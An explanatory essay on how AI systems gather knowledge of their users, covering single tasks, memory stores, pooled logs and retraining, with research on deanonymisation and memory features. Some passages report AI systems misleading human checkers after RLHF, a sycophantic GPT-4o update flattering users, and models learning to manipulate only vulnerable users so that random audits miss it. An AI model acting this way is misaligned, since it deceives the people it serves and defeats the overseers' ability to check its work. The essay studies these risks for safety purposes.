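# How AI systems accumulate knowledge of people: within one episode, across sessions, across users and across model versions

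## What does it mean for an AI system to accumulate knowledge of people?

AI systems gather information about the people who use them. A chatbot may guess a user's profession from the wording of a single question. A memory feature may store that guess for later sessions, and the company that runs the chatbot may train its next model on the conversations of millions of users. For most products this is a privacy issue, but it also bears on a proposal from AI safety research to build systems that solve technical problems while knowing little about the humans who use them and check their work. "Knowledge" here means information in the statistical sense: something in the system that would have been different if the people had been different.

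We call an AI system a solver if it receives a task, returns an answer and should do nothing else. In our running example, a firm employs 200 engineers who design circuits with a solver. Each engineer submits 50 tasks to every version of the solver. For each task, the solver proposes eight designs and the engineer picks one. The engineers make 10,000 picks per version, and each pick depends partly on the circuit and partly on the engineer.

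### Why anyone would want an ignorant solver

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), an essay by two researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the best-known case for keeping AI systems ignorant of people. It imagines an advanced AI system that designs a transit network for a new city. Its operators first test it on invented city data, and the designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the operators should now trust it with the real city depends on whether its makers built it with a "human model", such as a model of what people approve of. A system that models approval may produce designs that people would want on reflection, or designs that only look good to them in limited time, and the operators have only their own judgement to test it with.

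For example, suppose half of a solver's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 per cent. Now suppose the solver has a model of what reviewers overlook, and reviewers approve 60 per cent of its bad designs as a result. The probability drops to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent. The solver produces as many good designs as before, but approval is now weaker evidence that a design is good.

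In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that operators lose an independent audit of an AI system when it models people. They compare the system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high score becomes weaker evidence of what the student knows. Some of the problem remains without a human model, because operators who keep discarding flawed versions may keep one that fools them, but Kumar and Garrabrant consider that pressure weaker. They add that a good psychological model makes it easier for a faulty system to hide its activity or manipulate its operators.

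The best-known experiment on how often this happens in practice is weak evidence. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people, or a stand-in for people, rate highly. Human checkers working under time limits then approved wrong answers more often than before, by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 on programming tasks. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories so short that some 86 to 88 per cent of the reading examples no longer contained enough to settle the answer. The reward model never received the story. When they repaired one of the reading set-ups and moved it to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to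 72 per cent and the gaming of the reward disappeared. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

A failure in a real product is stronger evidence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and feed their doubts and anger. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before the launch, offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's user trials count thumbs among their measures, so the testing relied partly on the same kind of signal as the training. In its early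 assessment, OpenAI blamed several changes in combination, not just the thumbs signal.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that keeping knowledge of people out of an AI system also rules out a safeguard. Overseers who want to check how a system thinks, as well as what it answers, have to give feedback on its thinking. Nobody has a simple rule for doing that without human input, so the feedback carries information about the overseers, which the system picks up. Shah also doubts that a system without such information would be very useful, because singling out the behaviour people want takes a great deal of information about them. He would still rather see AI pushed towards physics and engineering than towards sales and marketing.

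Garrabrant discussed this with Shah in 2021, by which time he was making a different argument. He said an overseer might be able to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but that telling honest thinking about people from manipulation seemed close to hopeless. Shah agreed that the second distinction is harder but was much more optimistic about oversight, which accounts for most of their disagreement.

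Circuit design favors Garrabrant's side because a simulator can score power draw and timing without human involvement. That side's case is weaker for qualities the simulator can't score, such as whether a layout will be easy to maintain, because the firm relies on its engineers' opinions for those.

### The four routes

An episode is one run of the solver, from its first input, a specification, to its final answer, a set of eight designs. A session is one engineer's sitting with the solver, and it can include several episodes. A model version is one fixed set of deployed weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Deployment data is what the firm records while people use the solver, including their inputs, its outputs and their reactions. Pooled data is a single collection of records from many users.

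By these definitions, the engineer's pick falls outside the episode because it comes after the final answer. It can influence the solver only if something, called a carrier, brings it into a later episode. There are four routes, or ways in which information about people comes to shape what the system does.

| Route | How the information travels | A typical carrier | In the circuit firm |
|---|---|---|---|
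| Within an episode | The solver infers facts about a person from the task in hand | The input text | An abbreviation in a specification hints at where the engineer trained |
| Across sessions | The system keeps notes on one user and reads them later | A memory file | A note records that this engineer dislikes crowded boards |
| Across users | Records of many people shape what each of them receives | A shared log | The picks of 199 colleagues change the designs that the 200th sees |
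| Across versions | A new model takes over what an older one absorbed | The weights | Version 2 starts from the weights of version 1 |

The position paper *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reviews 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the past decade and concludes that memorisation of training data gets far more attention from researchers than its share of the harm justifies.

Retraining on user logs can carry information both across users and across model versions. Suppose the firm trains version 2 on all 10,000 picks from version 1. Information from each engineer then reaches a model that serves the other 199, and it also passes from one version to the next. Either kind of transfer can happen alone. If the solver consults a shared folder of past picks while it works, it can use information from all the engineers without any change to its weights. A new version can also inherit information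 from an old one without user logs.

Information from users can reach a new model version within hours. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, turns programmers' interactions with its Composer model into training signal and produces a new checkpoint, a saved set of weights, every five hours. It trains with real users to avoid the errors of simulated ones, since the person directing the work is much harder to simulate than a computer. The purpose of this kind of training is to learn how people react. Each checkpoint that goes into service is a new model version, so a version may last only a few hours.

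### A measure for what has accumulated

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely. If two things are statistically independent, their mutual information is zero.

Let $H$ stand for facts about the people concerned, here the tastes, habits and blind spots of the 200 engineers. Let $S$ be the starting state, meaning everything that shapes the solver's behaviour before the first input of an episode arrives: weights, standing instructions, memory files. Let $C$ be what arrives during the episode. The chain rule of information theory then gives

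$$I(H; S, C) = I(H; S) + I(H; C \mid S)$$

The left side is all the information about the engineers available to the solver by the end of the episode. The term $I(H; S)$ is the part that had accumulated before the episode began. The term $I(H; C \mid S)$ is the information the episode adds beyond $S$, which the solver could infer afresh.

Suppose an AI system has to work out whether an engineer prefers compact boards to cool-running ones, and both are equally likely at the start. A memory file indicates the right answer 80 per cent of the time, as does the wording of today's task, and their errors are independent. The file alone provides 0.28 bits of information and the two together provide 0.46, so the episode adds 0.18. If the firm deletes the file, it removes 0.28 bits of accumulated information, but the total falls by only 0.18, from 0.46 to 0.28, because without the file the wording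 contributes 0.28 bits instead of 0.18. Deleting a memory therefore reduces what the system knows by less than the memory contained whenever the next task reveals some of the same information.

The starting state $S$ is a set of files, and $I(H; S)$ measures how much those files depend on which people the firm employed. If the files would have been the same had the firm employed 200 other people, the term is zero. The term can be above zero even in a stateless design, where every episode of a model version begins from the same starting state. For example, every episode of version 2 can begin from the same weights, which the firm trained on these engineers' picks.

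$H$ also has to cover all 200 engineers, not only the one typing. The starting state might include a table of everyone's tastes, while the task contains nothing personal except a staff number. If $H$ described only the person typing, the formula would count most of the knowledge as coming from the episode, because the solver can't tell which row applies until it gets the number. When $H$ covers everyone, the whole table counts as accumulated.

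Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) count information in a similar way in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, which examines how many bits about its environment a system acquires per joule. They count only the information in the system's state after an episode that was not there before it, which is again a mutual information conditional on the earlier state. They also show that the state cannot gain more information about the environment than the episode's data contained. At the circuit firm, this limits how much the picks can reveal about the engineers. One choice among eight carries at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, so an engineer's 50 picks carry at most 150 bits about that engineer, and all 10,000 picks carry at most 30,000. The true amounts are smaller, since much of each pick reflects the circuit. They also depend on which designs the solver offers, because, as Takahashi and Hayashi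 point out, a system's earlier state can influence, through its actions, what data it gets next. A pick reveals little about an engineer's taste if the eight designs are nearly identical, and much more if they contrast.

### What the measure leaves out

Mutual information includes information that a given model may be unable to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an opponent's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are of no use to a reader who cannot break the code. Similarly, according to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a fact can be present in a neural network but hard to use if it is stored in a sufficiently tangled form. Experiments therefore tend to measure what a particular model can infer. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*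 (2026), for instance, gives an agent's accumulated record to a language model and checks how many of 24 attributes of the user the model gets right.

Such a result holds only for the model that did the inferring. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, stress that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, and that the same data can look random to one real observer and structured to another. A later model may infer quite a lot from a log from which today's model extracts almost nothing. If the mutual information is zero, no present or future model can extract anything, but a large value sets only an upper limit on what a model might be using.

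The measure also leaves out general knowledge of humans. Pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, can teach a model that people tire, skim long reports and like what is familiar. The model would know this whichever 200 engineers the firm had hired, so it is background knowledge and adds nothing to $I(H; S)$, though it does help a solver infer more from the clues in a specification. Pretraining can also store information about particular people in the weights. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes memorisation, in which a model stores and reproduces specific training examples, from inference, in which it reasons from the context it has at run time. If an engineer once posted designs on a public forum, the weights might hold information about that engineer before the first task is submitted, and this does count towards $I(H; S)$.

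So a solver can score zero on accumulated knowledge of its users and still contain a usable model of human approval. That model is enough to raise Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits. Knowledge of particular users also lets a system treat them differently from one another. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. In some runs, only 2 per cent of these users were open to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the others. An auditor who sampled a few dozen conversations at random could easily have missed the manipulation.

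## How much can a solver learn about a person within one episode?

A solver that begins an episode with no record of its user can still learn about them from the input, because a person wrote it. In the chain rule above, $I(H; C \mid S)$ measures the input's contribution. The solver uses its weights to interpret cues in the input. A model predicts text better if it takes account of who probably wrote it, so pretraining teaches it many associations between ways of writing and kinds of people.

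An engineer might write 4.7 microfarads as "4u7", a notation more common in Europe than in America. Asking for a chip that went out of production years ago suggests a long career, while confusing peak and average voltage suggests someone new to the field. The choice of problem also narrows the candidates. If only four of the firm's 200 engineers work on motor controllers, a motor controller specification rules out the other 196, even if its wording is neutral.

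### How small cues add up

Identifying one of 200 equally likely engineers takes $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits. A habit with three equally common variants, such as writing 4.7 µF, 4.7 uF or 4u7, provides $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. Five independent habits of this kind provide 7.9 bits, slightly more than the minimum. But they allow only $3^5 = 243$ combinations, and if these are assigned at random to 200 people, some engineers will share one. A single guess would then be right about 68 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent for seven habits.

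The habits also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Where an engineer trained affects notation, spelling, decimal signs and favourite standards. If it determined all five habits, together they would provide no more information than one, leaving about 67 candidates. In a milder case, each habit lets the solver predict the next one correctly 80 per cent of the time. The first habit still provides 1.6 bits, but each later one adds only 0.9, for a total of 5.3 bits, which leaves about five candidates. A solver that treats such cues as independent counts the same evidence several times and becomes too sure of its guess.

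The solver also needs a description of the 200 engineers to match a combination of habits to a name. Without one, it can only build a profile, such as a European with a long career who worries about heat. A profile may be enough to raise Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about audits, since it helps a system guess which flaws this reader will overlook.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how much easier users are to identify as cues accumulate. They split the activity of each of 9,781 Reddit users who discuss films into two profiles, then had language models match the profiles using film reviews alone. With the threshold set so that 90 per cent of proposed matches were correct, the system correctly matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles, and 48.1 per cent of those with ten or more films in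 common.

### Guessing attributes

Research on this ability in language models grew rapidly after *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab and colleagues. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the experiment used 520 Reddit profiles hand-labelled for eight attributes: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, birthplace and income. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, got 84.6 per cent of the attributes right on its first guess. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human investigators would, and they could still infer attributes from anonymised text.

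Those profiles each contained many comments, which is more text than one task usually provides. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) examined how much text a model needs to infer personal traits. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which users stated things like their age, gender or religion, and gave the rest to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. When it settled on the right country or gender, it typically did so within the first 5 per cent of a history, the smallest portion tested. That portion still averaged several dozen messages, far more text than a circuit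 specification.

The errors matter especially for a technical solver. The model's explanations showed that it treated technical topics as a sign that a user was male and technical skill as a sign that they were Western. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men and roughly half of the Pakistani users as American or British, and it placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Every engineer at the circuit firm writes about technical topics, so a solver with the same stereotypes would form confident but wrong profiles of many of them.

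*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) reports other kinds of error, found when people checked the attributes that a model had extracted from conversations. Among 1,225 attributes that annotators doubted, 53.9 per cent were overgeneralisations, such as "is learning French" for a user who had made one translation request. In another 16.1 per cent, the model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user. A solver could easily make the same mistake, for example by inferring that an engineer who specifies a hearing aid is hard of hearing. *StreamProfileBench* (2026) tested 14 models on more than 120,000 posts by over 7,000 people and found that the models kept outdated traits in their profiles when people's interests changed. That weakness matters less within one episode, where a profile has little time to go out of date.

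Personality seems harder to infer than demographics. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained a small language model on 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people to sort users into three levels of each trait. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that its accuracy reached at most 60 per cent. For extraversion, it beat the baseline by 44 per cent in conversations about relationships and personal reflection. A solver given only a circuit specification would not see such conversations. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three general-purpose models 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences and also found that their ability to infer personality was limited. Both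 studies used models well behind today's best, so they probably understate what a current solver could do.

### Naming an author from one text

Tests that ask a model to identify the author of a single text are the closest match to an episode. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on one text at a time, without web access, samples of the author's other writing or a list of candidate authors. Its largest test used 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote in 2020 for ICML, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been made public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of the reviews. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open model in the test,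 did so for 5 per cent.

A staff list could help the firm's solver, if it has one. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, Fable 5.2's score rose from 55 to 76 per cent when Desai and colleagues added the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers. It could not have scored above 84 per cent, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. Picking one name out of 3,672 takes 11.8 bits of information if all are equally likely, about four bits more than picking one engineer out of 200.

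These results do not carry over to an engineer who has never published anything. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 how well it knew each reviewer's name. It then identified the reviewer for 76 per cent of reviews by people it had rated as very familiar, and for none by people it had rated as unknown. On Reddit, it identified the commenter for 69 per cent of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but for 2 per cent of those by people with none. The model names an author by matching the text against information about that person already in its weights, which counts towards $I(H; S)$.

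Extra computation can partly make up for a lack of familiarity with a person. For 19 Reddit accounts that were only slightly familiar to Fable 5.2, its accuracy on the same comments rose from 8 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting to 44 per cent at the highest. The sample is small, but it illustrates that how much a solver learns depends on more than the information in the input. When the model stated a confidence of 25 per cent or more, it was right 87 per cent of the time. A system designed to treat recognised users differently could therefore use stated confidence to judge fairly well when it had recognised one.

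An agent that can search the web can identify a person it isn't already familiar with. Lermen and colleagues gave such an agent one partly redacted interview transcript from each of 33 scientists. It correctly identified nine and got two wrong, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not fully verify them.

Weaker models do much worse. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), the best of several open models reached 43.3 per cent. Switching models changed accuracy by up to 36.6 percentage points, so a firm that tests one solver for this ability learns little about others.

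### Representations of the user inside the model

A model might make these guesses only when asked, or it might routinely form a picture of its user and act on it. Researchers have tried to find out which by using probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B that recovered users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy, and took this as evidence of an internal user model. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) got almost the same accuracy from short sequences of words and characters in the conversations, without any language model. For age, both methods scored 98 per cent. The probes may therefore have detected only the wording of the conversations, although this does not show that the model lacks a picture of the user.

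To test whether a model's beliefs about a user affect its behaviour, changing its activations is better than reading them. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compressed what three small open models believed about a user into 128 numbers, altered those numbers and wrote them back into the model. In Llama-3.1-8B this flipped the model's answer about the targeted attribute in 78 per cent of cases, against 13 per cent for a random change of the same size. Lowering the user's inferred income made the model recommend cheaper travel, and changing the user's inferred intent changed whether it refused the same harmful request. The method is imprecise, since answers about other attributes also flipped 37 per cent of the time, but it shows that beliefs about the user affect what these models do.

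A solver's beliefs about a person may rest on cues that nobody would think to remove. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared gender-associated phrasing with the gender of the name at the end of a message. Probes recovered the phrasing almost perfectly and the gender of the name at best 72 per cent of the time, and only the phrasing affected the model's answers. This suggests that a firm that deletes signatures from its specifications leaves the more influential cue in place. The solver's visible reasoning may not reveal much about these beliefs either. Holmov and colleagues cite a finding by Zhong and colleagues that frontier models change their behaviour according to who they think the user is but rarely mention it.

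### Traces of people in technical tasks

Most of this evidence comes from personal or argumentative writing, and a circuit specification contains less of that. But in *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that even abstract puzzles carry information about whoever designed them, especially if the designer tuned them to stand in for problems that people care about. They gave no measurements. Later work has measured the effect well for code but hardly at all for proofs and designs.

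Programmers differ in how they name variables, indent lines and arrange loops. According to research reviewed in *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026), these habits persist across projects and programming languages. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025), GPT-4o correctly judged whether two pieces of code had the same author 87.2 per cent of the time without any task-specific training, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Caliskan and colleagues, cited in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026), found that some of the style even survives compilation, the translation of code into machine instructions.

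Chess shows how well choices alone can identify a person, because a list of moves contains no wording. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) identified the right player out of 400 in 98.3 per cent of cases, given 100 games. With ten games, and without the first 30 half-moves of each, accuracy fell to 11 per cent, which is well above the 0.25 per cent expected by chance but far too low for reliable identification. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and Sen, 2022) reached 98 per cent among thousands of players, again with 100 games. Purely technical choices can therefore reveal who made them, but each one reveals little, and a single specification is closer to one game than to a hundred. The 2020 study also found that a model fitted to one player tends to reproduce the kinds of blunder that player makes. If engineers are similar, their technical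 choices contain information about their blind spots, the information an independent audit most needs to keep from the solver.

For proofs, the closest work concerns Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and its main library, mathlib. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) found that OpenAI's proofs state more claims than mathlib's and leave more hypotheses unused. It warns that a finished proof reflects the author's tools as much as the author, because automated tools write parts of it. *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (2026) treats personal style as a nuisance and corrects for it. Neither paper tries to identify a human author.

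Even less has been published on designs. *On the Origin of Samples* (2016) proposed a field called "designometry", in which researchers would infer an artefact's maker from the artefact itself. *Designer Modeling through Design Style Clustering* (2020) sorted 180 rooms for a computer game into twelve styles and derived typical "designer personas" from the order in which people worked, but these personas describe types of designer and don't identify individuals. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for circuits or their specifications.

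Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, five keywords for each of 34 new papers on language processing and asked it to name two researchers who work on that problem. One of the two was an author of the paper in 12 per cent of cases. With the title and abstract, the figure was 53 per cent. When the model read the full text and had to name an author, it succeeded for 76 per cent of the papers. Much of the information about who wrote a technical document is therefore in its subject matter, which the solver needs to do the task.

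### Controls that reach this route

Resets, deleted memories and retraining bans all act on the starting state $S$. At best they reduce $I(H; S)$ to zero, but the solver can still draw inferences from $C$, which arrives afterwards. *Language Models Model Us*, an essay on GPT-3.5's ability to infer demographics from people's writing, notes that the model starts with a blank slate but users reveal more about themselves with every word they type. Limiting this inference requires changing either the input or the general knowledge the solver uses to interpret it.

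Removing explicit personal statements achieves little, as Zaman and Garimella's results show, but rewriting the text does more. Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon paraphrase texts to disguise their authors' style while keeping the meaning. Accuracy in identifying the authors fell from about 41 to 15 per cent on a set of private peer reviews. On research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35 to 31 per cent, presumably because the content was enough to identify the author. Training models to refuse is a poor substitute, because the models in this study declined fewer than 2 per cent of requests, and a model that won't name an author may still have recognised one.

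Standardising code has a similarly mixed record. *Style, Not Self* (2026) put code by several AI models into a uniform style and tested whether GPT-5's could still be told apart. On pairs involving GPT-5, language models without special training were right at most 58 per cent of the time, but a simple trained classifier was right 93 to 96 per cent of the time, using information that remained in the code. A firm that relied on this kind of clean-up would be assuming that its next solver will be no better at using that information.

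The firm could go further and replace free text with a form. Engineers would enter voltage, current, temperature and board size in fixed units and choose components from a list. Processing an input can never add information about its author, so for any standardising step $f$,

$$I(H; f(C)) \le I(H; C)$$

The reduction is large if the step makes many people's inputs identical. A form would remove all five writing habits from the earlier example but leave the problem itself. The motor-controller specification still carries $\log_2 (200/4)$, or 5.6 bits, and an unusual safety margin might separate the four remaining engineers. Rounding the numbers would hide some of that, but the designs would fit the need less well. The firm also loses the explanations that engineers put in free text, such as why a limit matters. If it uses an AI system to fill in the form from an engineer's notes, that system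 reads the original wording, so it has to be separate from the solver and pass on only the completed fields.

The solver should also receive nothing from the engineer except the form. A solver that can ask questions can draw out more than the engineer meant to include, and *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) describes this as an advantage of conversation for judging personality. Shorter episodes also limit what a solver can learn, since an agent that works for a day reads far more of its user's files and messages than a solver that answers one specification.

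The remaining control is to train the solver without human data. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI system trained in a program-generated virtual environment is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Such a solver would have no basis for linking "4u7" to Europe. Leaving out only text would not be enough, because the chess models learned individual styles from moves, and a solver trained on human-drawn circuits could likewise learn how people draw them. The firm would have to train it on generated circuits that a simulator scores. That solver could not read an English specification, so it would still need the form.

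## What builds up when a system remembers a user across sessions?

A solver without memory has to work out an engineer's tastes afresh in every session. Suppose each session's tasks hint at whether the engineer prefers compact or cool-running boards, and the solver reads the hint correctly 80 per cent of the time. Without memory, its guess is no better after a year than on the first day. If it stores its guesses and goes with the majority, and its errors are independent, it will be right about 90 per cent of the time after three sessions and 98 per cent after nine. In terms of the chain rule, memory adds information from one episode's input $C$ to the starting state $S$ of later episodes. It can also carry over the engineer's picks.

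### The memory cycle

A typical memory feature works in three steps. After a session, a model summarises the conversation. The system adds the summary to that user's store. At the start of the next session, it gives the model the stored text, or a selection from it, along with the user's first message. In the simplest version,

$$m_s = m_{s-1} \oplus \sigma(\tau_s)$$

where $m_s$ is the store after session $s$, $\tau_s$ is the transcript of that session, $\sigma$ is the summariser and $\oplus$ means "append". The weights stay the same throughout. The transcript $\tau_s$ depends on $m_{s-1}$, because the model had the store in front of it when it wrote its replies. A wrong guess in the store can therefore shape a conversation and end up in the next summary.

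*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) explains that designers can judge a system's safety from the current prompt and tool calls if it resets after every task. Those are no longer enough once the system keeps such a store, because a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence.

ChatGPT's memory has had three designs, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026). From April 2024, the model wrote short notes called saved memories during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that writes memories from past chats. A new version, which OpenAI began rolling out in June 2026, also revises memories over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a note about a past trip. Users can read and edit a summary of the memories.

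*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude extracts memories at the end of a session, and that many assistants now simply insert the stored text into the model's context. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) reports that memory is on by default in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and the companion app Replika, but not in Mistral's assistant.

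### What goes into the store

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT accounts. Eighty people, mostly in Europe and the United States, had obtained their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. For each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" or "note that". They found such words in only 84 cases, so ChatGPT had apparently created 96 per cent of the entries without being asked.

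A keyword search can miss requests that are phrased differently, but a larger audit had almost the same result. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found no sign that users had requested 95.4 per cent of 7,051 memory entries, which came from 766 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Their search allowed for misspellings and included Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu phrases. Both audits cover saved memories, the older design. With dreaming, a background process decides what to keep, so the share that users request is unlikely to be higher.

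Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the entries. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28 per cent, and something about the user's state of mind in 52 per cent. Nearly three quarters of the entries about states of mind recorded a desire, preference or goal. Human annotators agreed with the model 93 per cent of the time on states of mind but only 74 per cent on personal data, so the 28 per cent figure is less reliable. A list of what an engineer wants to see could be very useful to a circuit solver, which has little use for the engineer's name or religion.

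Most entries were accurate. GPT-4o classified 77 per cent as stated by users, directly or in other words, 14 per cent as following logically from what users had said, and 9 per cent as having weak support or none, although some of this last group may have come from uploaded files that it did not have access to. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." Zhang, Liu and August found the same kind of overgeneralisation in attributes extracted from conversations. Zaman and Hoque give examples in which ChatGPT recorded a passing symptom, such as a cough with an evening fever, as an ongoing condition. Mistakes like these do more damage in stored memory than within one episode because the system reads them again in later sessions.

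Users may also be unable to see everything a system has stored about them. In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues had two invented users talk to each of five assistants, then questioned the assistants about them. The memory users could view contained about 20 per cent less than the assistants had stored. When the invented users pasted in text that happened to contain words like "remember", Copilot stored 25 per cent more personal attributes and Claude 15 per cent more. Two invented users are a small sample, but the second result suggests that an engineer at the firm who pastes a colleague's email into a task may unintentionally add its contents to the assistant's memory.

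### How memory draws out more information

In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (October 2026), Masahiro Kaneko, Hiromi Arai and Timothy Baldwin tested whether an assistant that consults its memory changes what users say, or whether it stores only what they would have said anyway. They built 300 simulated users from the records of real respondents to the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Each user had 24 attributes, including age, income, occupation, citizenship and disability. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users and brought everyday requests to an assistant in 80 sessions of up to ten turns each. Four models played the assistant in separate runs: two commercial ones, Luna and Terra from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and two open ones, DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The users made the same requests in two conditions. In one, the assistant could read summaries of earlier sessions, and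 in the other it started every session with nothing.

In both conditions, the system added a summary to a record after every session. In the runs "without memory", the assistant never read that record during a conversation. The two records therefore cover the same number of sessions, and any difference between them comes from what was said in the conversations. After every fifth session, the assistant's model read the whole record and guessed all 24 attributes. At the end, the researchers also gave the records to two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. The table shows the average share of attributes that each model inferred correctly after 80 sessions, with less weight on attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income.

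| Model that read the record | Assistant had not used memory | Assistant had used memory | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own model | 53.3% | 59.3% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.5% | 66.3% | 7.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.3% | 64.8% | 7.5 |

The gap generally widened over the sessions. Early on, records from assistants that used memory sometimes revealed less than records from assistants that didn't, because users had less to explain and wrote fewer words. By the later sessions, the records from assistants with memory revealed more for all four models, and the final gap ranged from five to eight points.

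The gap is much smaller than the amount the models could infer from either record. Part of the 53 per cent comes from guessing common values, but a company that turned memory off and kept its logs would still hold most of the information. Such a log is not part of the starting state $S$ until someone connects it to the solver or trains a model on it. The table suggests that a stronger model will then get more out of it.

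Kaneko and colleagues traced the gap to the assistant's replies. In the opening message of a session, before the assistant had said anything, users stated the value of an attribute about equally often with and without memory. In later turns they did so in 18.5 per cent of messages with memory and 12.1 per cent without. With memory, 38.1 per cent of the assistant's replies carried forward a value that it could only have known from an earlier session. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts. In a later session the assistant assumes the user does shift work, and the user accepts this and adds a new detail, which is included in the next summary. Memory roughly doubled the rate at which users first stated a value they had only hinted at before, but barely changed the rate for attributes they had never hinted at.

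This suggests a loop in which each mention of an attribute leads to more disclosure and then to more mentions. To test this, the researchers continued the runs that had memory for ten sessions after session 40, while another model edited every reply. The editor removed all mentions of one randomly chosen group of attributes and left a second group alone. The researchers had separately measured how much removing a mention reduces disclosure in the user's next message. If mentions affected only that message, the removals should have reduced first disclosures over the ten sessions by about 9 per 1,000 attributes. The actual reduction was 21 per 1,000, with 37 first disclosures instead of 58. The ratio of actual to predicted reduction was 1.6 over the first five sessions and 2.3 over all ten, as expected if the effect compounds.

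Users could not easily get out of the loop. Correcting a wrong value reveals the right one, and in the ordinary runs the simulated users corrected 31 per cent of the wrong values that the assistant carried forward. When they neither corrected a wrong value nor declined to discuss it, the model predicted the same value again at the next check 46 per cent of the time.

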